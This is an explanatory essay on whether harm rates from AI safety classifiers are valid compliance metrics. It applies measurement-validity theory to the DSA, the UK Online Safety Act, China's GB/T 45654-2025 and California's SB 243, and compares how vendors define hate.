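# Do Harm Rates from Vendor Safety Classifiers Measure What Regulators Intend?

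## What a classifier-based harm rate is, and what makes it valid

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores content as harmful or not. A harm rate is the share of items, such as social media posts or chatbot replies, that the classifier labels harmful. Online platforms and AI companies handle far more text and images than their staff could review, so they run a classifier over the content, or over a sample of it, and count the items it flags. Some publish the share labelled safe instead. Either number is a compliance metric when a company presents it to a regulator or the public as evidence that it meets a legal duty or a standard.

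Anyone with the classifier's flags can check the count, but showing that the count measures what the drafters of the duty intended is much harder. Psychologists faced this problem with test scores in the 1950s, and political scientists faced it again when they tried to measure democracy. Most of the ideas needed to judge a harm rate come from these two fields.

### From content to flag to rate

OpenAI's moderation model, which is free for developers, is a typical vendor safety classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model accepts text and images. It returns an overall yes-or-no flag, a yes-or-no flag and a score for each harm category and, where relevant, the type of input that triggered the category. The categories and their definitions make up the classifier's taxonomy. Other safety classifiers are general-purpose language models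 that receive a written policy along with the content and return a verdict.

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match to what the developers trained the model to treat as harmful. A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of harm only if someone has calibrated the scores against human labels. A threshold turns the score into a flag, and the harm rate is the number of flags divided by the number of items. If the threshold is 0.5, a reply that scores 0.51 gets a flag and a reply that scores 0.49 does not, so the rate counts the first as harmful and the second as harmless even though their scores are nearly equal.

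A company may build and run its own classifier, as a large platform can afford to, or use a supplier's, as a small firm with a chatbot is likely to do. Both are vendor classifiers, and both are usually closed to outsiders. A firm with its own classifier writes the taxonomy, sets the threshold and can investigate the classifier's errors, but it also has an interest in the result. A firm that uses a supplier's classifier has less control over the figure it reports, because the supplier wrote the category definitions for customers in general, without that firm's legal duties in mind. The supplier may also know things about the model's training and errors that the firm does not.

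Vendors also design these tools for decisions about single items or accounts, rather than for measurement. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises developers to start with the overall flag for a first-pass decision, then use the categories and scores for logging, routing, audit trails or human review queues. Its example uses are filtering content, sending requests for review and intervening with accounts that submit flagged material. OpenAI also warns that a refusal, or another safety-aware reply, can still trigger a flag. A moderator who sees a flagged refusal can simply move on, but if the harm rate is calculated from flags, each flagged refusal raises the chatbot's rate even though it declined the request.

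### A million replies

Suppose a company's chatbot produces 1,000,000 replies in a month, and 2,000 of them breach the applicable legal standard, so the true share, or prevalence, is 0.2 percent. Suppose also that a panel of lawyers has read every reply and given each one a reference label, meaning the judgment that a qualified human would reach by applying the intended standard. The company doesn't have these labels and relies on a classifier that catches 80 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless replies.

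| | In breach | Not in breach | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,990 | 6,590 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 993,010 | 993,410 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The company reports 6,590 flags in a million replies, a harm rate of 0.659 percent, which is more than three times the true rate. Harmless replies outnumber breaches by about 500 to 1, so the classifier's small error rate on harmless replies produces more flags than its high success rate on breaches.

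Four measures describe the table, and a company that publishes only one of them can leave a misleading impression:

- Recall, the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags, is 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80 percent.
- Specificity, the share of harmless items that it leaves alone, is 993,010 out of 998,000, or 99.5 percent. The false-positive rate is the remaining 0.5 percent.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, is 1,600 out of 6,590, or 24 percent.
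- Accuracy, the share of all items that it labels correctly, is 994,610 out of 1,000,000, or 99.46 percent.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8 percent accurate, which is better than the classifier, and would produce a harm rate of zero.

If the company raises the threshold so that recall drops to 60 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, the classifier flags 1,200 breaches and 998 harmless replies. The reported rate falls to 0.22 percent, even though the replies are the same. This figure is close to the true rate, but only because the 998 false flags roughly offset the 800 breaches that the classifier now misses. In a month with fewer breaches or a different mix of harmless replies, the two errors would no longer balance.

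At the original threshold, the classifier is quite a good filter. Moderators who read only the 6,590 flagged replies, less than one percent of the traffic, would find four-fifths of the breaches. But the number of flagged replies is misleading as an estimate of how often the chatbot breaks the rules.

### What psychologists meant by construct validity

A construct is what a measurement should capture. In the example, the construct is how often replies breach the legal standard; for a social network, it might be users' exposure to illegal content. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading a number as a measure of its construct.

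The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before they release a psychological test. Two of its participants, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), stated the idea in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The familiar way to validate a test was to correlate it with a criterion, an independent measure that everyone accepted. Another was to show that the test items were a fair sample of a defined universe of items, as when a spelling test samples a word list. Construct validity applies when nobody accepts any criterion or universe of content as entirely adequate.

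Harm rates do not escape this difficulty when human reviewers supply the criterion, because the reviewers' labels are fallible too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case. A psychologist wants to know whether a patient's habit of counting dots in a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist explains that one patient seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which tipped the rating towards "rigid". Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. The psychiatrist's rating is another fallible measure, called the criterion only by convention. The same is true of labels from a hurried moderator applying a vague definition of hateful speech.

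Cronbach and Meehl replaced the single criterion with what they called a nomological network, the system of strict or statistical laws that relates a construct to other constructs and to things one can observe. In their example, a test correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation alone is consistent with the test measuring either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But the test also correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale and at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation.

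A harm rate can be tested in the same way. If it tracks breaches, it should rise when the company knowingly removes a safeguard and fall when the company restores it. It should rise and fall roughly with well-founded user complaints. It should not change much when replies become longer or when more users write in Portuguese. Each prediction that comes true adds some support. If one fails, the classifier may not measure breaches, the assumption about complaints may be wrong, or the comparison may have been a bad one. Cronbach and Meehl described the task as stating the degree of validity as definitely as the evidence permits, often as an upper and a lower bound, rather than reaching a verdict of "valid" or a single coefficient.

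According to their article, people who use the same word for different constructs cannot rely on the same validation. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. A vendor and a regulator who both speak of "violent content" may also mean different things by it. The article also places the burden of proof on the test, from the viewpoint of the person who has to act on the scores. By that rule, a regulator can decline to rely on a vendor's harm rate without first showing that it is wrong.

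### An interpretation or a cause

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The psychologist Samuel Messick built a general theory on this idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), arguing that validity is a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on that meaning. He applied the theory to any systematic summary of behaviour, including social indicators such as a school dropout rate, and a harm rate is also such a summary. The American testing profession adopted much the same view. Its *Standards*, as quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. So a supplier cannot accurately call its classifier "validated" without saying for which interpretation and use. The million-reply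 classifier supports the inference that the replies it flags deserve a second look, but not that 0.659 percent of replies break the law.

Messick named two ways an interpretation can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of the construct. A classifier with no category for fraud has this fault if the legal standard covers fraud. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to the construct raises or lowers scores, as when a mathematics test requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. Flags on refusals are an example. One harm rate can have both faults. The first tends to lower the rate and the second can raise it, so a plausible rate is weak evidence that either fault is absent.

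He also counted the social consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, which remains the most disputed part of his theory. It is easier to accept with his own qualification that harmful consequences count against validity only when they result from faulty measurement. If a chatbot company pays a fine because the classifier mistakes refusals for offences, the harm to the company results from bad measurement. But if its bot really does break the law more often than others, whether the fine is wise is a question of policy.

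Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that this tradition had made validity too complicated. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcome. Their earlier *Validity and Truth* puts the idea more simply, defining a test as valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. Evidence and argument help people find out whether a test is valid, but validity does not depend on them. On this view, researchers should spend less effort on how the attribute correlates with other attributes and more on how it affects the score.

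It is hard for a safety classifier to be valid on this account. Suppose one flags replies because they contain certain slurs. As long as unlawful replies tend to contain those slurs, the flags correlate with breaches and the rate looks plausible. But the slurs cause the flags, not the breaches, and the correlation lasts only while people keep using the same vocabulary. The problem is worse where the law depends on facts outside the text, such as who asked, in which country and with what intent. Two replies can then be identical word for word while only one is unlawful. A classifier that receives only the text must give both the same score, so variation in legality cannot produce variation in the score. Borsboom's first condition may not be met either. Where a duty uses words like "harmful" and no court or regulator has settled their meaning, it is unclear whether there is one definite attribute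 to measure.

The dispute continues (Newton and Shaw, 2015, *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*). For a compliance metric, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Messick's formulation suits a regulator better, because a regulator always has a particular use in mind and a classifier can work for one use but not another. Borsboom's condition is better for questioning an engineer about what in the item itself makes the score go up.

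### The four levels between a concept and a number

Neither theory gives a procedure for locating a fault, but political scientists came closer to one. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity" and proposed to sort out the confusion by separating four levels. The top level is the background concept, the whole range of meanings people associate with a word such as "democracy". The second is the systematized concept, the specific formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third is the indicators, which include any systematic procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves.

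Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the scheme to generative AI in *Position*. Their third level is the measurement instruments, which include classifiers, guidelines for human annotators, scoring rules and the procedures that combine many labels into one figure. Systematization leads from the first level to the second, operationalization to the third and application to the fourth. In a further process, which they call interrogation, people examine the results and may go back to revise a definition or an instrument.

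*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the levels with demeaning text. The background concept includes every possible definition of such text. A researcher might choose a definition based on dehumanizing or offensive associations, but that is still too loose to apply, so the researcher narrows it to a set of linguistic patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease. A classifier trained to find those patterns is the instrument, and its yes-or-no label for each output is the measurement. The chatbot example has the same structure.

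| Level | In the million-reply example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that legislators and the public might mean by harmful or unlawful chatbot output |
| Systematized concept | A written definition of a breach, precise enough to settle particular replies |
| Instrument | The classifier with its taxonomy and threshold, and the rule for counting flags |
| Measurement | A million labels, and the 0.659 percent that they add up to |

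For Adcock and Collier, a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the systematized concept. They deliberately keep arguments about the background concept out of this judgment. Whether a legal definition of hate speech is too narrow is a conceptual question, while whether the classifier finds what the definition covers is an operational one. Confusing the two wastes effort on fixes that cannot work, such as retraining a classifier to satisfy a critic who rejects the definition, or redrafting the definition because the classifier flags refusals.

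Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the top level, a concept such as "toxicity", to the third, a dataset and classifier, without writing down the second, a definition of the concept. The definition is then only implicit in the instrument, where lawyers, affected groups and the public have little chance to contest it. This matters for a harm rate because the second level is the one regulators are competent to comment on.

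They also answer engineers who say that they already test their classifiers on labelled data. Such a test addresses only one narrow kind of validity. Their other checks include whether the measurements agree with those of an independent instrument for the same concept, whether they differ from measurements of a similar concept (such as hostile tone that demeans no one), and whether they predict outside events. An instrument that proved valid enough in one setting also needs fresh scrutiny in a new one. This matters to any firm that relies on a supplier's published test results when it applies the supplier's classifier to its own users.

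### The criterion and the grader

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide a compact notation for the gap between the second level and the third. Their subject is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI system into bad behaviour and report the share of attempts that succeed. This attack success rate is a harm rate for a set of hostile prompts. They define a criterion *s*, which specifies for any prompt and response whether the response is truly undesirable, and call it an "oracle" because testers generally have no direct access to it. Where a regulation or company policy applies, they suggest thinking of *s* as an expert's decision on whether the response violates it. Testers instead use a judge *J*, which may be a person, a list of forbidden phrases or a language model. A safety classifier in this role is a grader. People therefore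 use a number produced with *J* to draw conclusions about *s*.

In the example, *s* is the column where a reply belongs and *J* is the row where the classifier puts it. Even the panel of lawyers only approximates *s*, because lawyers tire and disagree, but reference labels are the closest anyone can get to the criterion.

The choice of grader can change which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andriushchenko and two co-authors used two graders to score the same attack on two 2024 models. The attack's success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based grader, but 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet according to a grader built on ChatGPT. At most one of these rankings can agree with the criterion, and a buyer or regulator who saw only one grader's results would have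 had no reason to suspect that the other grader reversed the ranking.

A grader is accurate if it agrees with the criterion *s*, so accuracy is undefined unless *s* is precise. But a precise criterion does not guarantee a valid harm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply this definition perfectly, and the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

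### Repeatable and wrong

A measurement can be reliable, meaning free of random error, and still be wrong, though people often defend a measurement by showing that it gives the same result each time. The example's classifier may well flag the same 6,590 replies if it is run twice on the same million with the same version and threshold. If we treat the month as a sample of the chatbot's behaviour, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.68 percent, far above the true rate of 0.2 percent. The interval accounts for sampling variation but not for the classifier's errors.

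If the lawyers read only 1,000 randomly chosen replies and labelled each one correctly, they would expect to find two breaches but could easily find none or four, and so report a rate anywhere from zero to 0.4 percent. At that sample size, their method is unreliable but unbiased. Adcock and Collier note that scholars disagree on whether to call such a noisy measure valid, and they treat validity as a matter of systematic error only. A larger sample would make the lawyers' estimate more reliable, but it would only narrow the classifier's interval around the wrong value.

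### From rule to number

A published harm rate is the result of a chain of decisions made by different people. A legislature or standards body writes a duty in general terms, and a regulator or the firm's own lawyers turn it into a definition specific enough to decide particular cases. The classifier's developer separately writes a taxonomy for its own purposes, and the firm chooses which of those categories will stand in for the definition. The firm also decides what to count (replies, posts or views, in one country or everywhere) and draws a sample. The classifier scores each item and flags those that pass a threshold, with some false alarms and some misses. The firm then divides the number of flags by the number of items, perhaps after correcting for known errors, and publishes the result. Before the next reporting period, the developer may update the classifier, and managers who are judged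 on the figure will have time to learn what changes it. The regulator receives only a figure, such as 0.659 percent, and has little choice but to read it as the frequency of breaches unless someone outside the firm can test the earlier steps.

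## What the rules ask companies to measure

A rule about harmful content can address several separate constructs, including the amount of illegal content, people's exposure to it, the quality of moderation, and the harm done. Suppose a platform hosts an unlawful video for a day, and 1.5 million people watch it a total of 2 million times before a moderator takes it down. A measure of illegal content would count one item. A measure of exposure would count 2 million views or 1.5 million people. A measure of moderation quality would count one correct removal, though perhaps a slow one. Measuring harm would require finding out what the video did to the people who watched it. A platform can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

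European and British rules cover the first three, and mostly let the company or the regulator decide later how to measure them. China's standard for generative AI covers how a model answers difficult questions, and it sets both a test and a pass mark. None of these rules requires a company to measure the harm itself.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, imposes heavier reporting duties on larger services. Article 15, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires providers to report on their content moderation at least once a year, and exempts most micro and small firms. The report covers orders from authorities, notices from users, measures the provider took on its own initiative, complaints, and decisions it reversed. Article 24 requires online platforms to also report disputes sent to out-of-court bodies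 and suspensions of users who posted plainly illegal content or sent baseless notices and complaints. Article 42 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months.

Nearly all of these figures count the company's actions. They don't measure how much illegal content remained on the service or how many people saw it. A platform that removes a million posts may have a serious problem with illegal content, an active moderation team or a classifier that flags too many posts.

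Article 15(1)(e) requires providers that moderate by automated means, such as classifiers, to describe those means and publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by each official EU language in which they used automation, so a classifier that works well in English and poorly in Maltese should show up in the report. The indicators are meant to measure the quality of automated moderation. A provider can get a good result even when illegal content is widespread, for instance if it runs an accurate classifier on text while most of the illegal material is in live video.

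The Act does not define the indicators. Early reports varied widely in format and categories, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, which dates the first harmonised reports to February 2026. Those reports use the templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The first reporting period under the templates ran from July to December 2025 for very large platforms and search engines, and the first full period for other providers is calendar year 2026.

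### Accuracy, precision and recall of what?

The quantitative template has fields for accuracy, precision and recall. A company must fill in separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and may add rows for text, images, audio and video. The instructions also cover items that mix languages. If a German video with English subtitles breaks the rules, it counts as German when the violation is in the audio, as English when it is in the subtitles, and as both when the two contribute equally. If the violation is only in the pictures, the item is not counted in the language figures.

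The instructions are less clear about which items the three measures describe. They refer to accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". If this literally means only the removed items, recall and accuracy add no information. Suppose the company in the million-reply example automatically removed every reply its classifier flagged. Precision among the removed replies is still 24 percent. Recall must be 100 percent, because the group contains only replies the classifier flagged. Accuracy equals precision, because the only correct decisions in the group are the correct removals.

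The classifier's real recall was 80 percent. To report that figure, the company has to check replies that the classifier passed, because the 400 breaches it missed are among them. The template lets the company decide how to look for missed breaches and who judges whether a removal was correct, but the company must describe its inputs and method and justify its choice of indicators. Where possible, it should also describe how the error indicators vary between groups, such as demographic categories or types of product. Two companies can therefore report different quantities in the same field and both comply, provided that they explain their choices.

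### An exposure rate in a text box

The European rules come closest to asking for a harm rate in the qualitative template, which consists of text fields. A provider must set out "a measure of exposure to illegal or incompatible content" for the reporting period. The European Commission gives the example of the percentage of all views that went to content that was illegal or broke the provider's own terms. Where applicable, the provider must also estimate the average number of views such content receives before any moderation.

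This requirement goes further than the article it is based on. Article 15(1)(c) calls for "meaningful and comprehensible information" about moderation on the provider's own initiative, including the measures taken, the training of moderators and the use of automated tools, but it does not mention exposure. The Commission used its power to set the content of the reports to add exposure in the instructions, which changed what is measured from the company's actions to what users saw.

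Each company chooses its own method of measurement. It could draw a random sample of views and have trained people label the content, run a classifier over everything and count the flags, or use people to correct the classifier's count. These methods can produce very different results, as the lawyers and the classifier did in the million-reply example. The template also has no separate numerical field for the exposure measure. The figure goes into a text field that should hold no more than 5,000 characters, along with the company's account of its detection methods, so anyone comparing platforms has to find the number and work out what it means.

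The words "illegal or incompatible" cause a further problem because they let one percentage cover both illegal content and lawful content that breaks the platform's own rules. Suppose that on each of two platforms, 0.1 percent of views go to illegal content and another 0.4 percent go to lawful nudity, which only one of the platforms bans. The platform that bans nudity reports an exposure rate of 0.5 percent and the other reports 0.1 percent, so the stricter platform looks five times worse even though illegal content gets the same share of views on both. A regulator interested in illegal content would need separate figures, which the instruction does not require companies to report.

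Counts of moderation decisions are much easier to compare. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says readers can now compare the volume of decisions across platforms in areas such as cyber violence, the protection of minors, and scams. The categories also match those in the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection of the reasons platforms give for individual moderation decisions, so researchers can look for mismatches between the two. This is a useful check on a company's record-keeping, but both sets of figures come from the company. If a classifier mislabels satire as hate speech, the same mistake can appear in both sets without creating a mismatch.

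### The Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 lists the subjects on which the communications regulator, Ofcom, may demand information. Only services on a public register must publish transparency reports, and Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) explains that the regulator sets the requirements in notices to the companies. A notice specifies the information, the format and the dates, according to *Transparency reporting*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of the final guidance. *Online platforms receive final guidance on UK transparency reports* (2025), by the news service MLex, describes the reports as annual and says they combine core information with particular themes.

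Ofcom published the register on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). In its April call for views, *Transparency* (2026), Ofcom had said it planned to start issuing draft notices once the register was out. The notices, rather than the Act, determine which numbers British users will see.

The list itself is in Schedule 8 to the Act, *Transparency reports by providers of Category 1 services* (2024). For social media and other services that carry users' posts, its first three entries are quantities that a classifier could help to estimate:

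- the incidence of illegal content, content harmful to children and certain other kinds of content
- the dissemination of that content by means of the service
- the number of users "assumed to have encountered" it

In the example of the unlawful video, the incidence is one item and the number of users is 1.5 million. Dissemination might mean the 2 million views or the number of shares, and the Schedule doesn't specify which. All three measures differ from the percentage of views in the European template. One person who watches fifty illegal videos adds one to the count of users and fifty to the count of views.

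The word "assumed" is realistic, because a platform's logs can show that a video played on someone's phone but not that the owner was looking at it. To produce a number, a company needs one rule for what counts as an encounter and another for which items were illegal. If a classifier decides which items were illegal, the effect of each mistake on the user count grows with the item's audience. Flagging one harmless video adds one to the incidence, but could add 1.5 million to the number of users.

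Other entries in the Schedule concern the quality of moderation, such as the systems for finding and removing illegal content, and the design of algorithms that promote or restrict it. The Schedule does not specify an instrument for measuring any of this. Ofcom decides what information companies must provide and in what format, so it could specify a definition, a sampling method and a minimum amount of human review in its notices. Companies will choose whatever it leaves unspecified. Ofcom must also publish a report that draws conclusions from the companies' reports, which will be difficult if each company has measured incidence differently.

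### China's test and its 90 percent mark

China's GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their filing and registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies that have to meet the standard helped write it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

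The required number is the "qualified rate", the share of sampled model output that contains none of 31 listed safety risks. It must be at least 90 percent, which means a harm rate of no more than 10 percent. The risks fall into five groups:

- Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values. They include incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography.
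- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or occupation.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy.
- Two apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. One is grossly inaccurate content, and the other is content that contains no gross error but cannot help the user.

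"Safety" in this standard therefore covers politics, commerce and usefulness, and a classifier trained only on violence and hate speech would miss most of the risks on the list. Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, such as "other types of discriminatory content". The standard requires assessors to establish procedures and grounds for identifying each risk, which leaves much of the work of defining the risks to them.

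An assessor first builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of output that the service supports, and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the assessor can choose how to distribute the remaining 870 or more. The standard does not supply a common set of questions, so two models with the same qualified rate may have been tested on questions of quite different difficulty.

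The assessor then makes two checks. For the manual check, people judge the model's output on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. For the technical check, the assessor again draws at least 1,000 questions, and judges the output with "technical means such as keywords and classification models". The model must score at least 90 percent on both, so it fails if human reviewers find too many bad answers, even if the classifier is lenient. Neither the European templates nor the British Schedule contains an equivalent safeguard.

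Testing the classifier too would take little more work. Two random draws of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 will have about 500 questions in common. If people and the classifier judged the same answers to those questions, the assessor could see how often they disagreed and in which categories. The standard does not call for this comparison. Under it, classification models should cover all 31 risks but need not meet any minimum precision or recall.

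Because the pass mark applies to the total, a model can also fail badly in a few areas and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions might include 50 each on terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and separatism. A model that failed all 200 of those questions and no others would score exactly 90 percent.

### What the qualified rate describes

The rate is measured on test questions designed to bring out the risks. In its section on training, the standard defines a safety risk test question bank as questions capable of causing the model to produce risky outputs. A model could fail on 10 percent of such questions and still fail far less than 1 percent of the time in ordinary use, where most people want help with things like an email or a recipe. The rate is also a poor guide to which failures users will meet most often, because the assessor, rather than users, decides how many questions cover each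 risk.

The test also measures the model rather than the finished service. The standard defines model-generated content as the original output before any other processing. Many chatbots have a filter that checks the model's answer before the user sees it, but under this definition the filter does not affect the result. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent developers from putting a weak filter on an unsafe model. But it means the qualified rate does not measure users' exposure to unsafe answers, even for the questions in the bank.

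A model could reach a high qualified rate by refusing to answer anything, since a bare refusal contains almost none of the listed risks. The rules therefore require two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups. Human assessors test the model on at least 300 questions from each bank. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. If a company published its qualified rate without these two refusal rates, readers couldn't tell whether the model had answered safely or just refused to answer.

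The body of the standard sets the 90 percent mark as a requirement. The procedure is in an appendix labeled "for reference", though the requirement cites it as the test method. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in the Chinese industry.

### A stricter mark for the machine

The standard applies the same two checks to training data, with different pass thresholds. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Keywords, classification models or similar tools check at least 10 percent of the data of each type, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

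The standard gives no reason for setting a stricter mark for technical checks (98 percent) than for human ones (96 percent). One explanation may be that developers must already have filtered all their training data, using methods such as keywords and classification models. If a developer filters with a classifier and then runs the same classifier over what remains, the second pass should find almost nothing, so the technical mark would be easier to reach than the human one. Alternatively, the drafters may have expected automated tools to miss problems that people would notice, and raised the mark to compensate.

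On either explanation, the two percentages are not on the same scale, and data that scores 98 percent with a classifier may be dirtier than data that scores 96 percent with human reviewers. The same reasoning would seem to apply to model output, but there the standard sets the same 90 percent threshold for people and machines, treating the two methods as interchangeable without offering evidence that they are.

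### Crisis referrals and catastrophic risks

California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. As enacted, the law requires them to report the number of referrals they issued, rather than a rate, each year from July 2027. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the law does not specify any, so an operator may rely on a classifier if it can defend the choice.

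Such a count is hard to interpret because it rises when more users are in distress, when the service gains users, or when the operator makes its detector more sensitive. An operator whose chatbot missed every suicidal user would report zero referrals, as would an operator whose chatbot had no suicidal users. To tell these cases apart, the state would need the number of conversations and an estimate of how many users in distress the operator missed.

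Two other recent sets of rules, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, cover catastrophic or systemic risks from the most advanced models. Both call on developers to assess those risks and document the results, but neither sets a maximum share of harmful outputs. A developer may still support its assessment with an attack success rate scored by a grader, in which case it would largely choose the prompts, the grader and the threshold itself.

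| Regime | Number | Intended construct | Permitted instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, error indicators | Accuracy, precision and recall, by system and language | Quality of automated moderation | The company's own method, which it must describe |
| Digital Services Act, exposure measure | For example, the share of views that go to illegal or rule-breaking content | Users' exposure | The company's choice |
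| UK Online Safety Act, Schedule 8 | Incidence, dissemination or number of users, if Ofcom's notice requires it | Presence and spread of illegal or harmful content, and exposure to it | None named in the Schedule |
| GB/T 45654-2025, model output | At least 90 percent free of 31 risks | Model's behaviour on test questions | Human review and technical tools such as classifiers, with a pass on both |
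| GB/T 45654-2025, training data | At least 96 percent acceptable (manual) and 98 percent (technical) | Cleanliness of training data | Human review and technical tools such as classifiers, with a pass on both |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals | Operator's response to users at risk of suicide | "Evidence-based methods", unspecified |

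## How classifier categories differ from legal categories

Most commercial safety classifiers have a category for hate, and European law has a similar-sounding crime. The EU's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia (available on EUR-Lex) requires member states to punish certain intentional conduct. The main offence is publicly inciting violence or hatred against a group, or a member of it, on the basis of race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. The Decision also covers publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising crimes such as genocide, according to the Council of the European Union's *Statements to be entered in the minutes of the Council* (2008).

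For the main offence in the EU Framework Decision, a prosecutor must prove that the speaker intentionally and publicly incited violence or hatred against a protected group or one of its members. What else the prosecutor must prove depends on the country. Full harmonisation of criminal law is not currently possible because national traditions differ, according to a recital in EU Monitor's *Framework decision 2008/913*. Germany's version, section 130 of the Criminal Code, applies to incitement "in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace", as translated on the University of Nottingham's *Incitement* page.

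The law also changes over time. The German anti-discrimination organisation BUG explains in *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* that section 130 used to refer only to "segments of the population". Germany had to amend it because the Framework Decision also protects individual members of a group. The new wording expressly covers a post that incites hatred against one man because of his religion, while the old wording did not expressly cover the same post.

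### Four vendor definitions

OpenAI's moderation model has thirteen categories. Its hate category covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on any of eight characteristics, including race, religion, gender, disability and caste. A second category, hate/threatening, covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the group. Hateful content about a group not defined by one of these characteristics, such as chess players, counts as harassment.

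Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier that anyone can download, has two wordings for its hate category. The sample text in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* covers content that is hateful towards people because of a protected characteristic or that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". The model card, which a user reposted on Hugging Face as *Llama Guard 4 12B*, refers to responses that demean or dehumanize people and does not mention stereotypes. A mild joke about stingy Scots fits the first wording but probably not the second.

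Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's classifier, has a Hate and Fairness category. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, it includes any content that attacks a person or identity group, or uses discriminatory language about them, because of certain listed attributes, including personal appearance and body size. The classifier also rates each text for severity from 0 to 7.

Perspective API is best known for its toxicity score. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API also offers narrower scores, such as identity attack and threat. The service will close at the end of 2026, but researchers and publishers have used it widely, and its scores remain in many published results.

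| | EU offence | OpenAI, hate | Llama Guard 4, hate | Azure, hate and fairness | Perspective, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Inciting violence or hatred; denying or trivialising genocide | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate | Demeaning or dehumanizing people | Attacks and discriminatory language | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments |
| Target | Groups and members, by race, colour, religion, descent or origin | Adds gender, sexual orientation, disability and caste | Adds sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, caste and serious disease | Open list that includes gender identity, disability and body size | Anyone |
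| Intent | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned at some severity levels | Not mentioned |
| Public setting | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A discussion |
| Country | National law fills in the details | One definition | One default definition | One definition | One definition |

### Where the labels miss the law

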